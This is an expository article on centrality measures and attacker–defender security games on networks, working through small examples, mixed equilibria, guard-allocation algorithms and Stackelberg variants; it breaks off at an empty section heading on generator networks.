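# Centrality-based targeting in network security games

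## Central nodes, attackers and defenders: the basic notions

A network security game is a mathematical model of a conflict over a network, such as a power grid, a computer system or a group of people who pass messages to each other. The model reduces the network to nodes (the substations, routers or people) and links (the connections between pairs of nodes). One player, the attacker, tries to do damage by knocking out some of the nodes. The other player, the defender, can protect only a few of them. Since neither player can cover every node, each needs a way to tell which ones matter. The usual choice is a centrality measure, a rule that scores each node's importance from the pattern of links alone. Centrality-based targeting means attacking or guarding the nodes with the highest scores.

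The study of centrality began with small groups. In the late 1940s, Alex Bavelas and his laboratory at MIT ran experiments on people who had to solve problems by passing messages, and concluded that centrality was related to the group's efficiency and to whom its members saw as leader. Measures then multiplied, some of them nearly unintelligible, until Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reduced them to three basic ideas. Many more have appeared since then. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, describes over 400 measures, reports that more than forty new ones appear each year, and notes that there is still no universally accepted definition of centrality. When Riehl and Cao (2015), in *Optimal Defensive Resource Allocation for a Centrality-Based Security Game on Multi-Hop Networks*, modeled a game between an attacker and a defender with centrality scores as the stakes,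 they knew of no earlier work that had combined game theory and social network analysis in this way.

### Five measures

Five of the 400 centrality measures come up often. The formulas below are for a network of n nodes in which links run both ways and count equally, and there is a path between any two nodes.

Degree is the number of links a node has. In a network of n nodes, dividing it by n − 1, the most links any node can have, gives a score between 0 and 1. Freeman interpreted degree as a sign of how active a node can be in communication, since someone with many direct contacts is in the middle of the group's activity. A node with far more links than most is a hub. Degree is quick to compute, but it counts only immediate neighbours.

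Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to all other nodes, where the distance between two nodes is the number of links on a shortest path between them:

closeness(i) = (n − 1) / (sum of the distances from i to every other node)

Closeness centrality treats a node as important if it is independent or efficient, meaning that it needs few go-betweens and a message that starts there reaches everyone quickly. The formula fails when the network is disconnected, because some distances are then infinite. This is a problem when studying attacks, which often aim to disconnect the network. One fix is to sum the inverses of the distances, so that an unreachable node contributes zero.

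Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node:

betweenness(i) = sum, over all pairs (j, k) that do not include i, of (number of shortest paths from j to k through i) / (number of shortest paths from j to k)

Anthonisse and Freeman independently introduced betweenness centrality in the 1970s. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) interprets it as the probability that a random shortest path passes through the node. Freeman took it to measure control, because someone who sits between two others can withhold or distort what they send each other.

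Unlike Freeman, Riehl and Cao count a node as lying on a path when it is one of the path's two ends, because losing an end breaks the connection just as losing a node in the middle does. They then divide by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Every node is an end of n − 1 pairs, so the change adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking the same. It does alter the ratios between scores, which matter in a game. For example, a node on the edge of the network scores zero in Freeman's version, which would make it worthless as a target.

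Eigenvector centrality counts a node for more when its neighbours themselves score highly. The scores x solve

λ · x(i) = sum of x(j) over all neighbours j of i

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes have links to which). The definition looks circular, but for a connected network it has exactly one positive solution, up to a change of scale. Importance here means having important friends.

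Katz–Bonacich centrality counts all walks from a node, with longer walks discounted by a fixed factor δ between 0 and 1. A walk is any sequence of steps along links, and it may revisit nodes. If w₁(i) is the number of walks of length one that start at i, w₂(i) the number of length two, and so on, then

K(i) = δ·w₁(i) + δ²·w₂(i) + δ³·w₃(i) + …

A node's importance here is the sum of its direct and indirect connections, with nearer ones weighted more heavily. This sum is finite only if δ is below 1/λ. The ranking follows degree when δ is close to zero and eigenvector centrality when δ is close to 1/λ.

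Unlike most other measures, which started from someone's intuition about what it means to be central, this last one can be derived from a game. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) studies players who each choose how much effort to make, where one player's effort makes effort more worthwhile for that player's neighbours. As long as these feedbacks are not too strong, the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player's effort is proportional to 1 + K(i).

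The five measures are closely related. In *Centrality Measures in Networks*, Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016) proved that the standard measures all take a list of counts for each node (neighbours at each distance, walks of each length, or shortest paths of each length running through it) and add up the list with a discount. Eigenvector centrality fits as a limiting case. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing what to count. *Centrality and network flow* treats this choice as an assumption about traffic. A measure that counts only shortest paths suits traffic that travels only by shortest paths, but much traffic takes other routes.

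### A network of five nodes

Riehl and Cao illustrate their version of betweenness on a network with nodes a, b, c, d and e and links ab, bc, bd, ce and de. Nodes b, c, e and d form a square, and a is linked only to b.

There are ten pairs of nodes, and node b is an endpoint of four of them. It also lies on every shortest path from a to c, d and e, which adds three points. One of the two shortest paths from c to d goes through b and the other through e, so each of those nodes gets half a point for that pair. Node b therefore scores (4 + 3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75. Node c is an endpoint of four pairs and gets half a point each for a–e and b–e, so it scores 0.50, as does d by symmetry. Node e scores 0.45 from its own four pairs and half of c–d. Node a has only its own four pairs and scores 0.40.

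| Node | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness, ends left out | Betweenness, ends counted | Eigenvector (b = 1) | Katz–Bonacich (δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| c, d | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| e | 2 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| a | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The discount quickly reduces how much longer walks contribute to b's Katz–Bonacich score. The three walks of length one contribute 0.6, the five of length two contribute 0.2, the thirteen of length three contribute about 0.1, and all longer walks together contribute less than 0.07.

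Every measure in the table ranks b first and a last. Degree gives c, d and e the same score, but no two measures rank any pair of nodes in opposite orders. An attacker who can target only one node would choose b under any of these measures.

### Two cliques and a go-between

That agreement fails in a simple network made of two cliques (sets of nodes that are all linked to one another) of five nodes each and an eleventh node x with one link into each clique.

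| Node | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness, ends left out | Eigenvector (highest = 1) | Katz–Bonacich (δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0.56 | 25 | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| the two clique nodes with a link to x | 5 | 0.53 | 24 | 1.00 | 5.15 |
| the other eight clique nodes | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 4.58 |

Every message between the two cliques must pass through x, so x lies between 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of nodes. Each clique node next to x lies between its four clique-mates and the six nodes on the far side (x and the other clique), which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Node x ranks narrowly first in importance by betweenness and closeness, but last by a wide margin on the other three measures.

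Neither answer is wrong, because the best target depends on the attacker's goal. Ballester and colleagues give a similar example, in which one player bridges two fully connected groups of five. Removing that player disrupts the network, but removing a different player destroys the most links. An attacker who wants to stop the two groups from communicating should target x. Someone who wants to slow a rumour circulating within a tight group would do better to target one of x's neighbours.

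In a star, where one node is linked to every other node and there are no other links, the centre ranks highest on all the measures. Bloch and colleagues identified exactly which trees (networks with no loops) have the same ranking of nodes under all the standard measures, and these are very regular hierarchies. They left the general question open for networks with loops, which include nearly all likely targets of attack.

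### Attack and defence as a game

So far nobody has been choosing with an opponent in mind. To bring the opponent in, give each node a target value, the loss to the defender if an attack on that node succeeds. Suppose there are only two nodes worth considering, a hub with a target value of 3 and a side node with a target value of 1. The attacker hits one node, the defender guards one node, and neither sees the other's choice. Defence is perfect, meaning that a guard always stops an attack on the guarded node. The defender's losses are then:

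| | Defender guards the hub | Defender guards the side node |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits the hub | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker hits the side node | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Games stop being zero-sum when, for example, the attacker has to spend resources on the attack or cares about different nodes than the defender does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the attacker always hits the hub, the defender guards it. The side node is then the better target, so the attacker switches to it. The defender follows, which leaves the hub open, and the attacker returns to the hub.

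The solution is for each side to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If the defender guards the hub three times in four, an attack on the hub gains 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average and an attack on the side node gains 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker hits the hub one time in four, the defender expects to lose 0.75 whichever node they guard. Neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.75. At this equilibrium, the defender usually guards the hub, and the attacker targets it only a quarter of the time even though it is worth three times as much as the side node.

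The support of a mixed strategy is the set of nodes that it chooses with positive probability. If we add a third node worth 0.5 to the example, attacking it gains only 0.5 even when it is unguarded. This is less than the 0.75 available elsewhere, so the attacker ignores the node and the defender doesn't need to guard it. The support is still the hub and the side node. If the third node were worth exactly 0.75, the attacker could choose it with any probability from zero to one half without changing the expected loss. The value of such a game is unique, but the equilibrium strategies need not be, so Riehl and Cao's claim that games of this kind always have a unique equilibrium is slightly too strong.

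The order of moves can also matter. In a Stackelberg game one side, usually the defender, commits first, and the other sees the commitment before replying. A defender who openly places the only guard on the hub loses 1 for certain, because the attacker goes to the side node. A defender who commits to the three-in-four plan again expects to lose 0.75, because the attacker knows the odds but not where the guard is today. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi, 2018) uses the Stackelberg order. The defender spreads security resources over the whole network, and the attacker sees the result before planning anything. In Riehl and Cao's model, the attacker knows everything about the network except which nodes are protected.

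Real guards are rarely perfect, and an imperfect guard only lowers an attack's chance of success. If a guard lets 40 percent of attacks through, the two zeros in the table become 1.2 and 0.4. An attacker who hits the guarded hub now gains 1.2, more than the unguarded side node is worth, so "hit the hub, guard the hub" becomes a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

Where that 40 percent comes from is the business of a contest success function, a formula giving the chance that an attack succeeds from the resources each side puts on the node. The simplest version, after the economist Gordon Tullock, is

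chance of success = A / (A + D)

where A is the attacker's effort on the node and D the defender's. Two units of attack against three of defence succeed 40 percent of the time. Waniek and colleagues adapt the same idea so that defence costs the attacker time. In their model, capturing a node takes its degree plus its security resources, divided by the number of its neighbours that the attacker already holds. A node with five links and three units of security takes eight units of time to capture through one neighbour, and four if the attacker already has two.

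### The argument for hitting the top node

Top-k targeting means attacking or guarding the k nodes with the highest centrality scores. Borgatti's *The Key Player Problem* describes it as the natural first approach to picking targets in a terrorist network when the authorities can arrest or discredit only a few members, but goes on to reject it. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026) still recommend it for defenders, who would use degree, betweenness or closeness to choose which parts of a control system to monitor. They do so because finding the best choice takes far more computation, and they judged the loss of protection acceptable on randomly generated networks.

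Spelled out, the argument for top-k targeting rests on five premises:

1. A node's score measures the loss if that node falls.
2. The losses from several nodes add up.
3. Every node is equally easy to attack.
4. The other side does not adjust.
5. The ranking comes from the true network.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The damage from attacking a set of k nodes is the sum of their scores, so attacking the k nodes with the highest scores does the most damage. The following sections test the premises.

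Each of them matters, and the small networks above already raise some doubt about each. In the five-node network, which tests the first, c has a betweenness of 0.50. But removing c disconnects only the four pairs that include c, because a and b can still reach e through d over the same distance. Removing b disconnects 0.70 of all pairs, while removing a, c, d or e disconnects exactly 0.40. Betweenness correctly ranks b first, but the differences it shows among the other four nodes are real only if messages cannot switch routes. Borgatti gives a worse case, a network where one node is highest on every measure considered, yet deleting it disconnects nobody, while deleting another node splits the network into five pieces. *Identifying sets of key players in a social network* (2006) finds more generally that off-the-shelf centrality measures are not optimal for breaking up a network.

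Even Katz–Bonacich centrality, the measure with the strongest game-theoretic basis, may not identify the best player to remove. In the model of Ballester and colleagues, the player with the highest Katz–Bonacich score K(i) makes the most effort, but removing someone else may lower total effort more, because the remaining players also change their effort. To find the player whose removal lowers total effort the most, they introduced a new score, (1 + K(i))² divided by the discounted number of walks that start and end at i, counting the walk of length zero.

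The second premise fails when two high-scoring nodes are redundant, as Borgatti stresses. In the five-node network, every path from a to any other node runs through b, so an attacker who has already removed b gains nothing more by attacking a.

In Waniek and colleagues' model, the rule for capture times makes well-connected nodes slow to capture, at least at first. A hub may be both the most valuable node and the slowest to capture, and a ranking by centrality score alone leaves out capture time.

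Game theory undermines the fourth more than the others. Riehl and Cao cite earlier work in which attacks on the nodes with the highest betweenness hurt wireless networks more than attacks chosen by degree, but they add that a smart defender could easily predict and thwart such a strategy. In the two-node game, an attacker who always hits the hub gains 3 until the defender notices the pattern, and nothing after that.

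An error in the attacker's map can also change which node ranks first. Suppose that, in the two-clique example, the map is missing one link between two nodes in opposite cliques, neither of which is linked to x. On the map, x lies between 25 pairs and ranks first. On the true network, most messages between the cliques take the missing link, so x lies between only 4 pairs, and the two nodes at the ends of that link rank first with 16 each.

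## One attack against a guarded network

The simplest version of Riehl and Cao's model is a clean test of the fourth premise, that the other side does not adjust, because the other four premises hold in it. The attacker removes a single node, so there are no losses to add up. The defender's loss is, by assumption, that node's centrality score. Every node is equally easy to hit, and the attacker has an accurate map of everything except the guards. If attacking the most central node is still a mistake, the opponent must be the reason.

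The score of node i, v(i), is also its target value. The defender places δ guards, each on a different node. (This δ is unrelated to the discount in Katz–Bonacich centrality.) As in the game of the hub and the side node, defence is perfect and neither side sees the other's choice. With one guard, the table of losses has the same form as before. The row for an attack on node i contains v(i) everywhere except for a zero where the guard is on node i.

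Riehl and Cao use betweenness, but the same mathematics works for any measure of network performance that splits into a positive contribution from each node.

### Why neither side can settle on a node

The chase between the hub and the side node also happens in larger networks. If more than δ nodes are worth something, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium in mixed strategies does exist, as it does in every game with finitely many choices, and we can find it by making each side indifferent. Let g(i) be the probability that the defender guards node i. An attack on node i gains v(i) · (1 − g(i)) on average. If the attacker is willing to spread attacks over a set of k nodes, all k must offer the same average gain, which we can call L. Otherwise the attacker would drop the worse ones. Solving for g(i) gives

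g(i) = 1 − L / v(i)

The guard probabilities must add up to the number of guards. Adding the formula over the k nodes gives k − L·S = δ, where S is the sum of 1/v(i) over those nodes. Therefore

L = (k − δ) / S

The attacker's probabilities come from the defender's side of the game. If the attacker hits node i with probability p(i), a guard there saves p(i) · v(i) on average. If some nodes offered larger savings than others, the defender would move the guards to those nodes and leave the rest open, and the attacker could exploit that. So p(i) · v(i) must be the same for all k nodes, which means

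p(i) = 1 / (v(i) · S)

The attacker hits each node with a probability inversely proportional to its score. With no guards, the expected loss would be k/S, and each guard reduces it by 1/S, which again gives (k − δ)/S. This is the value of the game, L, because with their respective probabilities the defender can keep the expected loss at or below L against any attacker, and the attacker can keep it at or above L against any defender.

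### Which nodes are in the support

The derivation took the k nodes as given. Riehl and Cao's algorithm finds them:

1. Sort the nodes from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Add them to the support one at a time, keeping a running total S of 1/v(i).
3. After each addition, compute L = (k − δ)/S.
4. Stop when L is greater than the score of the next node, or when there are no nodes left.

The stopping rule works because an attack on an unguarded node gains that node's full score. If a node outside the support had a score above L, the attacker would switch to it. A node with a score below L is not worth attacking even when unguarded, and the formula for g(i) would give it a negative probability of being guarded. Adding a node with a score above L raises L, though never above that node's score, and adding one with a score below L lowers it. The right support therefore maximizes L, and a single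 pass down the list finds it.

With one guard and three nodes scoring 1, 0.9 and 0.3, putting the first two nodes in the support gives S = 1 + 1.11 = 2.11 and L = 1/2.11 = 0.47. The third node's score of 0.3 is below L, so the algorithm stops. The attacker never hits that node and the defender never guards it. Including it in the support would lower L to 0.37 and give it a guard probability of −22 percent.

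Each step takes a fixed number of operations, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Riehl and Cao compare this with general methods for linear programming, whose running time grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power 3.5. Their count leaves out sorting and computing the scores. For betweenness, computing the scores takes far longer than the rest. The proofs are in a longer article, *A Centrality-Based Security Game for Multihop Networks* (2018).

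A node's guard probability depends on the rest of the network only through one number, L, so the nodes could plausibly work out their own protection without a central planner. In *A Centrality-Based Security Game for Asynchronous Multi-Hop Networks*, Brinkhorst (2016) studied how well an algorithm for doing this performs when the nodes do not all update at the same time.

### The five-node network with one guard

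For the five-node network of the last section, with one guard and the betweenness scores that count path ends, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Nodes in the support | S | L | Score of the next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c | 3.33 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| b, c, d | 5.33 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| b, c, d, e | 7.56 | 0.397 | 0.40 |
| b, c, d, e, a | 10.06 | 0.398 | none left |

Node a only just gets in. Its score of 0.40 is barely above the 0.397 that the other four nodes already offer. The equilibrium is:

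| Node | Score | Chance that the defender guards it | Chance that the attacker hits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.75 | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| c | 0.50 | 20.4% | 19.9% |
| d | 0.50 | 20.4% | 19.9% |
| e | 0.45 | 11.6% | 22.1% |
| a | 0.40 | 0.6% | 24.9% |

The attacker and the defender both always choose among the most central nodes, but with different probabilities. The defender favours the most central of these nodes, while the attacker favours the less central ones. Centrality-based advice therefore identifies the right nodes for both sides but gives the attacker the wrong probabilities. Here the attacker's most frequent target is the node that every measure ranked last.

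Against this particular defender, the attacker could do just as well by hitting b every time as by using the equilibrium odds. An attack on b gains 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.398, and an attack on a gains the same, 0.40 × 0.994. Those odds protect the attacker against a defender who changes plan. The next table compares four rules for choosing a node. The middle column is the loss when a defender uses the rule and the attacker replies as well as possible. The last column is the gain when an attacker uses the rule and the defender replies as well as possible.

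| Rule for choosing a node | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0.50 | 0 |
| At random, in proportion to the score | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| At random, all five equally often | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Equilibrium odds | 0.398 | 0.398 |

An attacker who picks nodes in proportion to their centrality scores does worse than one who ignores the scores. For the defender, always guarding b is a poor plan, but it beats spreading the guard evenly, because an even spread leaves b open four times in five. On a real wireless mesh network, Riehl and Cao found a similar penalty for predictability, with a loss of 0.232 for guarding the top node compared with 0.171 at equilibrium.

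### More guards

Having several guards does not make the problem much harder. Since the attacker hits only one node, only each node's chance of being guarded matters, not which nodes are guarded at the same time. A defender with five guards and fifty nodes has 2,118,760 sets of nodes to choose from, but needs to calculate only fifty probabilities.

The defender can turn the probabilities into a daily plan by laying the nodes end to end along a line, giving each a stretch as long as its guard probability. With two guards, the line has length 2. The defender draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and guards the nodes whose stretches contain the points u and u + 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so no node gets two guards. In the five-node network, the equilibrium probabilities are 60 percent for b, 40 percent each for c and d, 34 percent for e and 25 percent for a. With the nodes laid out in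 that order, a draw of 0.3 puts the guards on b and d, and a draw of 0.7 puts them on c and e.

Losses in the five-node network, when the attacker replies as well as possible, are:

| Guards | Always guard the top nodes | Guard all nodes equally often | Equilibrium odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.298 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

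A defender who always guards the top nodes gains nothing from a second guard, because it goes to c and the attacker hits d, which is worth just as much. With four guards, the loss is still 0.40, since the attacker knows that a is unguarded. With two or more guards, choosing nodes at random beats top-k guarding in this network.

Adding guards does not change the attacker's odds here, because the support already contains all five nodes. The odds can change drastically when the support grows. In the earlier example with scores 1, 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker never targets the third node when there is one guard. A second guard lowers L to 0.18, below 0.3, so the third node enters the support and the attacker's odds become 18, 20 and 61 percent.

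Always guarding the top nodes is the defender's best strategy when the attacker sees where the guards are before choosing a target. Any placement of δ guards leaves at least one of the top δ + 1 nodes open, so the loss is at least the score of node δ + 1, and guarding the top δ nodes limits the loss to that score. Dantzig (1952), in *Algorithm for computing optimum distribution of local defense*, worked on a harder problem of this type, in which the opponent discovers how M defence units are assigned to T locations and then spreads N resources to do the most total damage. In the five-node network, hiding one guard's position reduces the defender's expected loss from 0.50 to 0.398.

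### Hiding, seeking and guarding

Games like this one were studied before they were applied to networks. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, a 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg studied attack and defence when each side knows the other's capacity but not its choices. RAND was a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. If all n targets have the same value and the attacker strikes once, then under the formulas above both sides choose uniformly at random, and the loss is that value times (n − δ)/n. The two sides' probabilities can therefore differ only when the targets have unequal values.

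*The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), a popular introduction to game theory also written at RAND, presents the two-node game from the last section as a problem about two installations, with the same numbers and odds. Williams pointed out that a player loses nothing if the enemy learns these odds and the whole record of past choices. Only the next choice has to stay secret, and the player can ensure this by using a chance device to make it.

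In another of Williams's examples, two bombers fly together and one carries the bomb. If fighters attack the carrier, it survives 80 percent of the time in the better-protected position and 60 percent in the other. The bomber crews should put the bomb in the better-protected position two times in three, and the fighters should attack that position just as often. The bomb then gets through 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always travels in the better-protected position.

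The fighters do damage only if they choose the same position as the bomb, so they have to go where it is likely to be, whereas an attacker facing a guard does damage only if the two choose different nodes. Both games involve hiding, but in the guard game the attacker hides, by choosing one node among many, and the defender searches.

John von Neumann had used the phrase "hide-and-seek" for a game of the first type. One player picks a cell in a table of positive numbers, and the other names a row or column and collects the number if the cell lies in it. According to *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024), von Neumann showed in 1953 that solving this game also solves the assignment problem, which asks for the best way to match people to jobs. In *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann*, Merrill Flood later published a simple method for computing both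 players' best strategies.

### The attack set in Stackelberg security games

The results closest to Riehl and Cao's come from work on airports and airlines. In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) studied how to schedule air marshals over thousands of flights. They used the Stackelberg order, in which the defender first commits to guard probabilities. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side when it is guarded and one for each side when it is not, and the targets need not form a network.

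They defined the attack set as all the targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff under a given defence. Extra protection for a target outside this set changes nothing, since the attacker would not choose that target anyway. Their fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, therefore builds the largest attack set possible. It starts with the target that has the highest payoff for the attacker when unguarded, then adds others in descending order of that payoff. At each step it raises the protection of the targets already in the set until their expected payoffs are no higher than that of the target being added.

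In the five-node network, ORIGAMI would start by guarding b one third of the time, which lowers the gain from attacking it from 0.75 to 0.50, level with c and d. Lowering all three to 0.45, the score of e, takes a guard probability of 0.40 on b and 0.10 each on c and d, or 0.60 of a guard in total. Lowering all four to 0.40 takes 0.98 of a guard. The remaining 0.02, spread over all five nodes, lowers the gain from attacking any of them to 0.398. Node a gets almost no protection because the guard is nearly used up before the gain from attacking the other nodes falls to a's score.

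ORIGAMI admits the next target if there are enough guards to bring the others down to its level. When a blocked attack gives the attacker a payoff of zero, this condition is algebraically the same as Riehl and Cao's, that the next score is above L, and its formula for the guard probabilities reduces to 1 − L/v(i). Riehl and Cao, who do not cite this work, had solved a special case of a known problem. ORIGAMI also handles games where the attacker's penalty for being caught varies by target. In these games it can also stop because some target already has a guard all the time and cannot be protected further.

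The two approaches agree despite the different order of moves because of a general result. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions give the same answer in any finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that the defender can commit to a randomized placement and not just a fixed one.

### When the two sides value nodes differently

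Real attackers and defenders rarely have exactly opposite interests. An attacker may want publicity, or may care about only one customer of a power grid. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs still coincide if the defender's losses are a fixed multiple of the attacker's gains. If they are not, the model needs two values for each node, one for the attacker and one for the defender.

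The derivation by indifference still works. Each side's odds have to keep its opponent indifferent, so they depend on what the nodes are worth to the opponent rather than on that side's own values.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from any successful attack, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at the first, second or third target. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards all three equally often, even though a capture at the third is worth most to it. The attacker chooses the targets with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, favouring the one where a capture is worth least to the defender.

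Suppose that the defender of the five-node network loses betweenness, as before, but the attacker wants to cut as many links as possible and so values nodes by degree. Node b is now worth 3 to the attacker, c, d and e are worth 2, and a is worth 1. The defender guards b with probability 45 percent, c, d and e with probability 18 percent each, and never guards a. The attacker gains 1.64 links on average, more than node a has, so the attacker ignores a, which was the most frequent target under the old values. The attacker hits nodes with higher betweenness less often, choosing b 18 percent of the time, c and d 26 percent each, and e 29 percent. The attacker's values determine which nodes are attacked, and the defender's values determine how often the attacker chooses each of them.

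Moving first helps the defender in this game. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender's expected loss is 0.397. If the defender announces the same guard probabilities, the attacker is indifferent between b, c, d and e, so the defender can make e the attacker's best choice by guarding it very slightly less. The attacker then hits e, where the expected loss is only 0.368. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, including this one, every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan for the defender. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker has watched the guards can therefore use the Stackelberg plan either way. This guarantee fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

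A defender who does not know the attacker's values can use the zero-sum plan computed from the defender's own scores. In the five-node network, this plan keeps the expected loss at every node to 0.398 or less, so the limit holds whatever the attacker is after. Against the link-cutting attacker, the expected loss is 0.398, which is 0.03 more than the 0.368 under a plan made for that attacker.

The result also bears on how to treat a node whose loss would be ruinous. Williams warned that averages are a sensible guide only for a player who can survive the bad draws. For anyone else the numbers in the table are wrong, and correcting them will probably make the game no longer zero-sum. Suppose that losing b would do the defender of the five-node network twice the harm given by its score, while the attacker's gain stays at 0.75. In equilibrium the defender still guards b with a probability of 47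 percent, since guarding it more would only make the other nodes more attractive to the attacker. The chance of an attack on b falls from 13 percent to 7 percent.

### When attacks and guards cost money

In the models so far, the attacker always attacks and the defender has a fixed number of guards. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) drops both assumptions. Attacking has a cost and the attacker may choose not to do it, while the defender pays for each guard and can buy any number. The model otherwise resembles Riehl and Cao's, with at most one attack, perfect defence, and a different loss for each facility.

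Suppose an attack on the five-node network costs 0.30, in the same units as the scores. To make every attack unprofitable, the defender must hold the attacker's average gain at each node to 0.30, which means guarding each node i with probability 1 − 0.30/v(i). These probabilities add up to 1.98, so the defender needs 1.98 guards on average.

When both sides move at the same time, the defender cannot deter the attacker completely. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would have no reason to buy guards, and without guards the attacker would attack. If guards are cheap, the defender therefore buys the 1.98 guards on average and the attacker strikes some of the time. The chance of an attack is the price of a guard times S, which is 10.06 here, so at a price of 0.05 the chance is 50 percent. At 0.099 an attack becomes certain, and above that price the defender starts to leave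 some nodes open.

If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the guard probabilities, 1.98 guards (or a fraction more) stop the attacks. Using that many guards is worthwhile until the price of a guard reaches about 0.30, three times the threshold in the simultaneous game. Above that price, the defender does better by guarding only b, one third of the time, and accepting an expected loss of 0.50.

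## When both sides choose the most central node

The chase between attacker and defender can arise in a very simple game. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that one perfect sensor and two equivalent routes are enough to rule out an equilibrium in fixed choices. A less reliable sensor can make such an equilibrium possible, as in the game of the hub and the side node, where both sides chose the hub when the guard let 40 percent of attacks through.

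### How leaky the guard must be

Suppose an attack on a guarded node succeeds with probability q, and an attack on an unguarded node always succeeds. Let a1 be the target value of the most central node and a2 the target value of the second most central node.

If both sides choose the top node, the attacker gains q·a1 on average. The best alternative is the second node, which is open and worth a2. The defender has no reason to move, since taking the guard away would raise the loss from q·a1 to a1. So both sides stay exactly when

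q · a1 ≥ a2

No other pair of fixed choices can be an equilibrium. If the guard and the attack are on different nodes, the defender does better by moving the guard to the node under attack. If both are on a less central node, the attacker does better by attacking the most central one.

When q·a1 is strictly greater than a2, the top node is the attacker's best target whatever the defender does, because the worst result there is better than the best result at any other node. In that range, assuming that the defender does not adjust has no effect on the attacker's choice.

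The condition is hard to meet when the leading nodes are close in value. In the five-node network with a square, b scores 0.75 and c scores 0.50, so the condition holds only if the guard lets two attacks in three through. In the two-clique network, the go-between x lies between 25 pairs of nodes and each of its neighbours lies between 24, so a guard at x would have to let 96 percent of attacks through. If two nodes tie for the highest value, the condition fails for every q below 1.

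Extra guards make the condition on q easier to meet. A defender with enough guards covers every node worth more than q·a1, including the top one, and the attacker still attacks the top one. With three guards in the five-node network, q only has to be at least 0.60. Two of those guards never face an attack, but if either were removed, the attacker might switch to the node it had protected.

### A star with five nodes

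In a star network with a hub and four leaves, the hub lies on the shortest paths of all ten pairs of nodes. It therefore scores 1 on Riehl and Cao's version of betweenness, which counts a path's ends as lying on it. Each leaf is an end of four pairs and scores 0.4. Both sides therefore choose the hub when q is at least 0.4.

All the standard measures rank the hub first and the leaves equal last, but they give different ratios between the two scores, and the ratio is what the condition depends on:

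| Measure that sets the target values | Hub | Leaf | Smallest q at which both sides choose the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, ends left out | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Katz–Bonacich (δ = 0.2) | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Betweenness, ends counted | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Eigenvector | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Closeness | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The six centrality measures agree on the ranking, but if a guard lets 45 percent of attacks through, attacking the hub is the equilibrium under only four of them.

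Below the threshold, the equilibrium is the mixed equilibrium from the last section, except that a leaky guard counts as only 1 − q of a perfect guard. With the endpoint-counting scores, the expected loss is (4 + q)/11, and the attacker attacks the hub with probability 1/11, or about 9 percent, regardless of q. The probability that the defender guards the hub rises smoothly from 64 percent at q = 0 to 100 percent at q = 0.4.

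The attacker's behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. If the guard lets 41 percent of attacks through, the attacker always targets the hub. If it lets 39 percent through, the attacker targets a leaf ten times in eleven. The expected loss barely changes, from 0.41 to 0.40. An attacker who doesn't know the guard's quality to within a few percent can't tell which of these nearly opposite plans is the equilibrium. Near the threshold, though, the attacker loses little by guessing wrong if the defender keeps to the equilibrium odds.

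### Disturbing a network of generators

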